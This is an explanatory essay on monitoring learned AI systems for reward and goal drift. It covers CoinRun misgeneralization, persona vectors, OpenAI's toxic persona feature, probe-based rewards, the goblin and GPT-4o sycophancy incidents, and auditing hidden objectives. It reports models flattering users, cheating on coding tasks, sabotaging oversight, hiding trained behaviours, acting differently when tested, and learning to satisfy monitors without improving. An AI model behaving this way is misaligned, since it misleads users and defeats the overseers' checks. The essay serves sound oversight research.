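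The reward was for the coin and the policy had learned to go right, but the value function had learned to assign high value to the end wall. The researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The predictions peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, yet all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An operator who read both the reward and the value function would have got the wrong idea of what the policy would do.

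More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins at varying points in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But developers can only separate things that they realise have always occurred together. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to pursue that position.

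The support assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the cheapest internet plan was too slow for several video calls whenever customers asked about it during training. The assistant may have learned to give this warning whether or not it is true. When the company doubles the plan's speed in week 5, the operators update the truth feature, which correctly gives the warning a low score. The reward passes Monday's check, but the assistant still tells customers that the plan is too slow. Further training will discourage the warning, but only after customers have received it. A habit can also spread beyond the setting where it earned a reward, as happened with OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality.

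### Feature expectations from logs

The most direct way to find out what a policy pursues is to measure what it brings about. Operators can estimate each feature expectation from N logged sessions:

μ̂_i = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_t γ^t φ_i(n, t).

Here φ_i(n, t) is the score for feature i at step t of session n. In the earlier three-question session, an assistant that was always candid had an approval expectation of 0.54, and one that flattered one time in five had 0.98. If the flattery occurs at random, the total for a session has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average over 100 sessions has a standard error of 0.05, and the rise in approval is more than eight times that. Operators could detect the change with this measurement even if the reward had not changed, and they don't need access to the network's internals.

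The estimate also depends on who the customers are. If more of them start asking easy questions, approval may rise even though the policy hasn't changed. Operators can distinguish a change in customers from a change in policy by having the launch version and the current version answer the same set of conversations. A harder problem is that logs only cover situations that have come up. Logs from CoinRun's training levels would have shown an agent that collected the coin almost every time, and researchers had to move the coin to find out what the agent was pursuing.

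Brown and Young did this systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, and retrained some of them on a second goal. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, with 100 mazes for each pair.

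The researchers used these choices to give each object a score, with the chance of an agent preferring A to B equal to σ(score of A − score of B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. A feature's value is the average score of the objects that have it. Suppose a red cross scores 3, a black cross 2, a red ring 1 and a black ring 0. Crosses average 2.5 and rings 0.5, while red objects average 2 and black ones 1. This agent therefore cares about shape twice as much as colour, even if its reward never distinguished between the two. The scores also correctly predicted which object was more popular in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even about objects they had never seen.

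Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the shared feature more and learned to value the new one less. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. These results are another reason for the support assistant's operators to measure the policy again after restoring the launch weights. However, they come from small networks in mazes, and language models may behave differently.

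### Persona vectors

Measuring behaviour only covers the cases that someone thinks to test. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, measure traits in a language model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the only input needed is a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait, such as sycophancy, and again under instructions to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the average activity in the two sets of answers:

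v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (4, 3) in sycophantic answers and (1, −1) in candid ones. The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. On a fixed set of neutral prompts, the launch version's activity averages (2, 1), which gives a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the average a month later is (2.5, 1.5), the reading is 2.7, so the model has moved towards sycophancy.

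*Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports that the Anthropic team found persona vectors could predict how fine-tuning would change a model's traits and identify the training data likely to change them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesises that this is possible because a persona vector acts as a gateway to many behaviours the network can already produce. On this hypothesis, narrow training on bad code shifts the model along an existing "evil" direction because this is easier than learning one isolated bad habit.

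*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readings of this kind track a model as it trains. The researchers extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, from each of four open models. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the model had moved along each direction. A statistical model used these seven numbers to predict how often the language model would give misaligned answers. The researchers counted a version as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

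On three datasets not used for calibration, the monitor missed about 4 of the 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 251 safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm no later than the behavioural test did. It also outperformed the simpler monitors tested, including one based on a single "evil" persona vector.

A single reading can mislead because harmless training also moves a model. Two of the Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one resulting model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The seven traits together separated them. Operators should therefore track several traits, even if they are worried about only one. They may also have to recalibrate the monitor when they change the model or how it trains.

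Internal readings can reveal changes that don't show in a model's behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. In Llama, which answers without reasoning first, the internal readings and the behaviour changed together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, the internal readings shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. But with reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training data was harmful. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as well. A company that tested a model with reasoning on, then turned it off to save money, could therefore expose a change that its tests had missed.

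The names of persona vectors need testing as much as those of reward features. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal behaviour, so a change in the "sycophancy" reading might partly reflect a change in how readily the model refuses. A vector extracted at launch could also go out of date, though *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found, somewhat reassuringly, that vectors taken from an early stage of training still steered the finished model. Companies that rent a model through an interface can't read its internal activity and have to rely on its behaviour.

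### OpenAI's misaligned-persona feature

Persona vectors require someone to choose the traits in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead searched for whatever had changed inside OpenAI's GPT-4o when it became misaligned. They fine-tuned it on incorrect advice in areas such as health and car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

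Their method, called model diffing, has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activity. Theirs had 2.1 million features.
2. Run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 44 prompts, and rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
3. Take the top 1,000 and strengthen each in the original model to see whether it causes misaligned answers. Suppress it in the fine-tuned model to see whether the answers improve.
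4. Name the features that have the strongest effects by reading the texts that activate them.

Ten features remained. The most influential one was active mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

The feature also worked as an early warning. When researchers trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, the feature became substantially more active with only 5% incorrect examples, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active, and other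 tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

For a system that learns from its users, a rise in this feature could reveal a bad batch of training data before the system's behaviour changed. It wouldn't prove that the behaviour was going to change, since the model trained on 5% bad data might never have misbehaved, but it would be a good reason to inspect the data before the next update. Fixing the problem early may also be easy. In one of their tests, a few hundred correct examples were enough to undo the misalignment, though safety training had helped Shao and colleagues' self-trained model much less.

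Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, it was easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was short. Months of updates could change the model's internal activity so much that the autoencoder no longer fits it. Searching for unknown problems would also take more work. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to provoke misalignment, the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100, but an operator would have had to interpret the others to find it.

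*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But most of the features with the largest changes in activity were unrelated to alignment and reflected things such as the structure of a conversation. The size of a feature's change also did not predict its effect on behaviour. An alarm triggered by the largest changes would therefore mostly react to harmless ones, so operators need to test a feature's effect before they set a limit for it.

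### Why a rewarded score becomes less reliable

Operators who find a feature that measures truth well will be tempted to reward it. But choosing answers by their scores also selects for the scorer's mistakes. Suppose the true quality of answers and the scorer's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operators generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

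| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Quality improves, but the score rises more than quality does, and the gap grows when there are more options to choose from. Training repeats this selection many times, and its results can be worse than the table suggests. Kaplan notes in a review of earlier work that models trained against a monitor can learn to satisfy it without behaving better.

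### Rewarding a model's own features

*Features as Rewards* tests this risk on a real language model. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They estimated that having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check every claim by searching the web would cost about $344,000 for 300 training steps. They instead trained probes, small networks that read a model's internal activity, to predict Gemini's verdicts, which reduced the scoring cost to about $3,800.

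Training worked as follows:

1. One probe located the factual claims in an answer, and another estimated how likely each was to be false.
2. If a claim seemed likely to be false, the model had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a suitable passage.
3. A third probe scored retractions and a fourth scored corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

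The two probes scored the passages using the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed them. Training could change what the policy wrote, but not the probes or the frozen copy.

The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it chose the best of 32 candidate passages for each correction. Inserting the passages while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction. The retractions and corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The trained model alone made only 10% fewer false claims. The original model made about 31% fewer when it had the monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections, so much of the benefit didn't require training on the probes.

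The researchers looked for signs that the model had found an undesirable way to improve its score. Its answers still contained about 63 factual claims each, so it hadn't become vague. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The probes also selected passages equally well whether they were applied to the frozen model or the trained one, although this result comes from a single training run.

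The researchers conclude that in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe. They say this could plausibly change with more optimisation, and that more work is needed to find out. Training lasted only 360 steps, whereas a deployed system might train on the same probes for months.

Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and judged the final results, using much the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently missed a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn to miss it too, training would reward it, and the evaluation would not catch it. The researchers reduced this risk by checking labels by hand. Their results are good evidence that the model improved by Gemini's standards, but somewhat weaker evidence that it became more truthful.

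### Keeping some measurements out of the reward

#### Features that are only logged

A developer can record some features without ever rewarding them, as Byrnes proposed for his interpretability-only thought assessors. In the example with 32 answers, a second scorer with independent errors would give the chosen answer 1.5 on average, its true quality. The gap between that and the rewarded score of 2.9 would alert the operators. But if the second scorer's errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, its average would be 2.6 and most of the gap would disappear. Two truth features trained on the same customers' ratings are therefore poor checks on each other. The support assistant's operators could instead reward one trained on ratings and log another trained on technicians' measurements.

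The researchers expected the monitoring probes in *Features as Rewards* to keep working on the trained model because the probes were never part of the reward. Their flags were correct 85% of the time, but they found only 56% of the false claims. A logged feature can therefore miss many problems even if its flags stay mostly correct.

Separation also weakens if developers use the logged feature to choose between versions. If operators train eight versions of the assistant each week and release the one with the best logged truth score, they also select for the scorer's errors, as in the table. Rejecting an update only when its score crosses a limit has a smaller effect, but the effect can build up over many updates. The same concern applies to preventative steering, which uses a persona vector during fine-tuning to keep a trait from developing. Operators who use it need a different measure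 of that trait.

The system can't learn from a feature that operators keep out of the reward. Rewarding the best available measure of truth might well make the assistant more truthful, at least at first. If operators have only one good measure, they have to choose between training on it and being able to trust it later.

#### Probe sets that the system never trains on

Keeping test cases out of training prevents the system from learning their answers, but developers can still gradually fit the system to the tests if they adjust it after every bad result. One way to detect this is to add new cases to each check. If the assistant passes 95 of 100 old cases but only 85 of 100 new ones of similar difficulty, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance.

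A policy could also behave differently because it recognises a test. This matters when operators test the policy's own answers, but not when they check the reward by scoring fixed answers, since the policy doesn't write anything. Kaplan found that behaviour had shifted just as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but could not rule out the problem. Test cases that resemble ordinary customer messages reduce the risk, and internal readings on neutral prompts provide a partly independent check.

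#### Frozen copies of the scorer

Operators can score the assistant's latest answers with both the current truth feature and a copy frozen at launch, then look for disagreements. The frozen copy keeps its original mistakes, and if it supplies the reward, the policy can adapt to them throughout training. It is safer to use the copy only for comparison. Even then, some disagreements will come from errors in the frozen copy, which isn't updated with new facts.

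#### Human spot checks

People make at least partly different mistakes from automatic scorers, so even a few human reviews are valuable. If the assistant flatters 2% of its customers, a reviewer needs to read about 150 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, which takes 12.5 hours at five minutes each. For a problem that affects one conversation in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 conversations, or 250 hours.

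Reviewers can find rare problems faster by starting with conversations where the rewarded and logged features disagree. But they still need a random sample to estimate how common a problem is and to find cases where both features are wrong. The assistant must not influence which conversations they review, because that could skew the result, just as choosing when to ask for ratings might. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the transcript, such as the technicians' measurements, because a false assurance that fooled the customer could fool them too.

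## Diagnosis after a problem is flagged, compared with periodic checks

OpenAI has published accounts of two problems in ChatGPT that it diagnosed after they appeared. It took months to explain a mostly harmless verbal habit. It withdrew a model that flattered users within days, but could offer only a tentative explanation of what had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage this style in training, but the signal also unintentionally tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

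The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

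The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again:

1. It looked at where the behaviour was concentrated. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.
2. It looked for a reward that favoured the behaviour. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to favour the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.
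3. It tested whether the behaviour had spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only with it.
4. It searched the sample answers that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate, and found many goblins and gremlins there. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most of the frogs were legitimate.

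OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward made creature metaphors more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs became sample answers for further training. That training made the model more likely to use such metaphors, with or without the Nerdy instruction.

The evidence against the Nerdy reward is good but not conclusive. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, answers that mentioned them would have scored higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a share of 76.2% requires at least 21. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Engineers could separate the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the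 same answer again. OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids any mention of such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Wired reported the instruction a day before OpenAI explained it, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the network,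 and OpenAI's post includes a command for running Codex without the instruction.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

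That account blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

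A reward signal can lose influence without anyone lowering its weight. Suppose the support assistant's operators add thumbs-up ratings as a fourth reward feature with weight w, and this feature gives the candid answer 0.2 and the flattering one 1, the same scores that approval gives them. The total reward is now 0.84 + 0.2w for the candid answer and 0.72 + w for the flattering one. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once w is above 0.15, although the three original weights are still 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

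Testing changes separately can also miss a problem that they cause together. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments independently before combining them into one model, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. If three adjustments each reduce the candid answer's lead of 0.12 by 0.05, any one of them leaves it ahead by 0.07, but all three together put flattery ahead by 0.03.

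#### What the tests missed

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test tracked it. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

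The A/B test was weak evidence because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had started using as a reward signal. A model trained on those ratings should get better ones whether it has become more helpful or more flattering.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the changes "may have played a part". It doesn't report retraining the model with one change left out, which would have shown how much that change contributed. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could protect users without a confirmed cause by going back to the previous version, but it needed one to avoid repeating the mistake in the next update.

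### Looking for a fault nobody has described

In both cases, engineers knew which behaviour they had to explain, but sometimes an auditor has only a vague suspicion. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then had separate teams try to discover it with interpretability and prompting tools. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) calls the study insightful but says such work is limited because it typically tests for values chosen in advance or searches for one objective that the organisers already know.

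*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. The researchers taught each behaviour to copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using either sample conversations or documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess to it, again in one of two ways, which gave 56 models.

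The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question the target model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
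| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool has the target model continue raw text instead of replying in a chat. A helper model writes many different openings for the target to continue. This variety matters, because text completion without the helper did no better than ordinary chat. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

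Access to a model's internal activity helped with some targets, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any of them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced useful evidence by themselves often didn't help the auditor. The auditor sometimes used them too little, failed to separate evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from good evidence.

The auditor's success depended on the type of conversation it used. It reliably identified flattery through ordinary chat, because flattery appears in everyday replies. It identified excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs, but in 41 when it could read Petri's longer conversations. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, access to those conversations reduced its successes from 60 to 37. Operators who rely on one set of scenarios could therefore miss a fault that another set would easily reveal.

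The 58% success rate overstates how well an operator would do. The researchers knew the right answer and could see whether it was among the ten guesses. An operator would have to investigate all ten without knowing whether any was right. However, a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better guesses.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an approach at OpenAI in which reasoning models examine users' reactions to detect and diagnose misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. This should work well for habits that annoy people. Flattery is harder to catch this way because many users respond to it with thanks.

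### Rebuilding a reward from training checkpoints

Chen and colleagues' own method, Obj-Disco, tries to work out what an unreadable reward has been teaching a model. It needs the reward's scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It then approximates the reward for prompt x and answer y as a weighted sum of a few objectives in plain language:

r(x, y) ≈ Σ w_n r_n(x, y).

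Each r_n is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives for an objective such as "increase response length and verbosity". The operator chooses the maximum number of objectives. The search works as follows:

1. Sample 100 prompts and keep the 25 on which the objectives found so far predict the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, three prompts at a time, and ask it for two candidate objectives.
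3. Select the candidate that reduces the prediction error most.
4. Accept it only if other judge models give similar scores from its description and its average score follows a simple trend during training.
5. Repeat with the new list of objectives.

Suppose a reward model has a hidden rule that gives an answer 0.6 for being specific and 0.3 for being long. Four answers, one for each combination, earn 0.9 (both), 0.6 (specific only), 0.3 (long only) and 0 (neither). If the search may use only one objective, it picks "specific", which leaves a typical error of 0.18, compared with 0.37 for "long". The largest remaining error is on the long but vague answer, which earns 0.3 when the prediction is 0. The next round therefore concentrates on this answer and has a good chance of identifying length as the missing objective. With both objectives, the fitted weights are 0.6 and 0.3 and the error is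 zero.

#### What "over 90%" means

Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco consistently captures more than 90% of reward behaviour. To measure this, they trained a new policy on the reconstructed reward and scored its answers with the original reward. They then divided its average score by that of a policy trained on the original:

Model-Fit = E[R*(answers of policy trained on R̂)] / E[R*(answers of policy trained on R*)].

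R* is the original reward and R̂ is the reconstruction. The researchers tested two language models and two training algorithms. Some runs used an original reward built from three known objectives, and others used open reward models. Only Obj-Disco consistently passed 90%, though asking a language model for a complete list of objectives sometimes came close.

This test is demanding in one respect, because the reconstruction has to work as a reward in actual training. But a score of 90% doesn't mean that the reconstruction explains 90% of the variation in rewards. The ratio doesn't subtract what the model scored before training, so if an untrained model scores 0.80 and a fully trained one scores 0.88, the untrained model already has a Model-Fit of 91%. The ratio also depends on where the reward's zero lies. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which answers training favours, but it would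 raise a ratio of 0.5/1.0 (50%) to 1.5/2.0 (75%). Obj-Disco's lead over the other methods is therefore more informative than the 90% figure.

In a separate study, people saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four other answers. They picked the answer from the Obj-Disco policy 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the method that asks for a complete list and 20.6% for the model before training. Choosing at random would have given each 25%. The reconstruction therefore reproduces some of the original behaviour, but the resemblance was far from obvious to these readers.

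#### Finding an unwanted objective

In the experiment most relevant to monitoring, Chen and colleagues trained a language model on an open reward model that its developers had intended to promote helpfulness. They then tried to recover what the reward model rewarded. In one run, Obj-Disco found three objectives: more specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). The researchers read samples and confirmed that the trained model showed the unwanted behaviours.

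Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 trials (58.8%). The method that asks for a complete list found none. A version of Obj-Disco limited to a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1% of trials. With this many trials, the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

That result probably overstates how well a list of features written in advance would work in practice. The fixed list in the experiment came from a language model that had already seen how the answers changed during this training, and an operator writing a list before training wouldn't have that information.

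The names Obj-Disco finds for objectives still need testing. In another study, people looked at examples it had selected to illustrate an objective and tried to pick the right description out of four. They succeeded 39.9% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but they still chose wrongly in most cases.

### Which checks would have shown OpenAI's faults

Nobody has rerun either OpenAI case with periodic checks in place. The table is reasoning from the company's accounts, not a finding.

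| Check | Goblins | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list of reward signals and weights | No, because the signal's name didn't mention creatures | Would show the added signal before training, but not its effect |
| Score fixed answers and compare with an earlier baseline | No, if the preference for creatures was already in the baseline | Yes, before training, if the set paired candid answers with flattering ones |
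| Measure named behaviours in each new version | No, since nobody had listed creature metaphors | Yes, before 24 April, with a test for sycophancy |
| Compare all word frequencies between versions | Yes, by the launch of GPT-5.1 | Perhaps, through more words of praise |
| Search openly for what the reward favours | Possibly before GPT-5.1, if the sample included Nerdy conversations | Probably before release, if the search covered the combined reward |

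The goblin problem is hard to catch with periodic checks because the reward may not have drifted. If it favoured creatures from the start, comparing it with the launch version would show no change, however often OpenAI did so. Testing the feature's name with edited answers would have worked only if somebody had thought to add a goblin to an answer. An open search might also have missed the problem. Obj-Disco is designed to find systematic trends rather than isolated oddities, so it could have described the whole change as "more playful metaphors", which is what OpenAI wanted.

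Counting every word doesn't require such foresight. Suppose "goblin" appeared in one response in 10,000 before GPT-5.1. A 175% rise would take it from about 100 to 275 in a million responses, a difference of nine standard errors, which would stand out even among tens of thousands of words. Many other words would also change in frequency for harmless reasons, such as a new film or a change in what users ask about, and someone would have to sort through them.

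OpenAI already had the count for "goblin" in November, but it had no rule requiring an explanation for such a large rise. If the company had then broken the mentions down by personality, it might have found the Nerdy reward up to four months earlier, provided the mentions were already concentrated in that personality. Whether this would have prevented the problem in GPT-5.5 depends on when that model's training began.

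Sycophancy was already a named feature. OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. A modest set of test conversations would probably have been enough to detect it. For example, a tester could present the same poor business plan as their own and as a stranger's, and measure how much more the model praised it when it was presented as their own.

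### How the two approaches compare

#### Delay

Suppose a fault appears suddenly at a random time and each check has a chance p of detecting it. If checks take place every T weeks, the average delay is

T(1/p − 1/2).

If each weekly check has a 0.55 chance of catching a problem, detection takes about nine days on average. If the chance is 0.05, it takes 19.5 weeks, which is longer than OpenAI took between first counting goblins and retiring the Nerdy personality. Frequent checks that are unlikely to catch a problem can therefore be slower than waiting for complaints.

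The sycophancy case also shows that complaints can reveal a problem quickly. The release began on a Thursday and the problem was clear by Sunday, so a check every Monday would have come a day later. A fixed schedule suits gradual change, such as the support assistant's eight-week drift. When a product changes in large steps, checking before each release is more useful.

#### Problems covered

Periodic checks of named features cover only what their designers have listed. Post-hoc diagnosis can begin with anything someone notices, including behavior the designers didn't list. But people don't report falsehoods they believe, and they may not object to flattery. If a system misleads only a small group of users, engineers may never notice a pattern in their complaints. A periodic check that scores the truth of the system's statements against independent evidence can find such a problem without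 a complaint.

#### Cost while nothing is wrong

Suppose the support assistant's checks take ten hours a week, and a serious fault appears every two years. If the checks shorten the fault from 16 weeks to 3, the company uses 1,040 hours of staff time to avoid 13 weeks, or 80 hours for each week avoided. That would be too much for a fault like the goblins, but worthwhile if the assistant were misleading customers about medical equipment.

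Post-hoc diagnosis also requires preparation, because engineers need records from before the problem was flagged. OpenAI could audit the Nerdy reward because it had training outputs with and without the creatures. In a small test of Obj-Disco, Chen and colleagues found the unwanted objective in three of four trials with the full series of checkpoints, but in only one of four with just the first and last. A company that deletes intermediate checkpoints and reward scores to save on storage may later be unable to explain what happened.

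#### Causal evidence

A periodic check can show that a feature has changed, but it rarely shows why. If the estimated weight on approval rises, the cause could be new customers' ratings, a bug or a different grader. Diagnosis gives better evidence when engineers change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same, as Wang and colleagues did when they strengthened and suppressed the toxic persona feature. OpenAI's evidence about the goblins is weaker than that, and its evidence about sycophancy is weaker still.

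Regular readings make it easier to find the cause of a problem. A system that updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, goes through about 34 versions in a week and 570 in four months. If one update caused the fault, engineers can find it by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most six tests after a week and ten after four months. Weekly readings therefore save only a few tests if the company has kept every version. But if a habit grew a little with each update, no single update caused it, and a weekly record of its growth may be the best clue available.

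#### Repair

Early detection makes repair easier mainly because less later work depends on the fault. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but by the time it understood the goblins, they were in the data for another model. Operators who check before each release also know which earlier version passed and can return to it.

A rollback doesn't remove the cause, and it throws away the update's improvements. If OpenAI had trained the next version of GPT-4o on the same combination of rewards after the rollback, the flattery would probably have returned. A good diagnosis allows a narrower repair, such as removing one reward signal and filtering the affected data. It can also improve later checks. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also said the goblin investigation produced new tools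 for auditing model behaviour.

### Repeating the diagnosis on a schedule

Byrnes objected to pausing a brain-like AGI to study its world model, because developers would have to redo the research as the AI learned. The same objection applies to diagnosis. To show how much work this would be, he imagined a model with 10 million unlabelled entries and a billion connections between them, in which a plan might be a list of a few thousand entries. One reader proposed simulating a policy's plans inside the model and discarding any policy that led to disaster. Byrnes asked how anyone would tell from such a list whether a plan would kill 200 million people. He also estimated that a person consults and edits their own world model about five times a second. An AI working at that speed would make 18,000 edits an hour, and a human reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 300 hours.

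One reply is that software can repeat the research. Obj-Disco works from the reward and the model's answers, so nobody has to label the model's internals. Operators could rerun it after each month of learning without pausing the system. If the 58.8% success rate held for a particular fault and the runs were independent, three runs would have a 93% chance of finding it at least once. Other faults could be much harder to find, and repetition won't help if the sampled prompts never bring out the behaviour.

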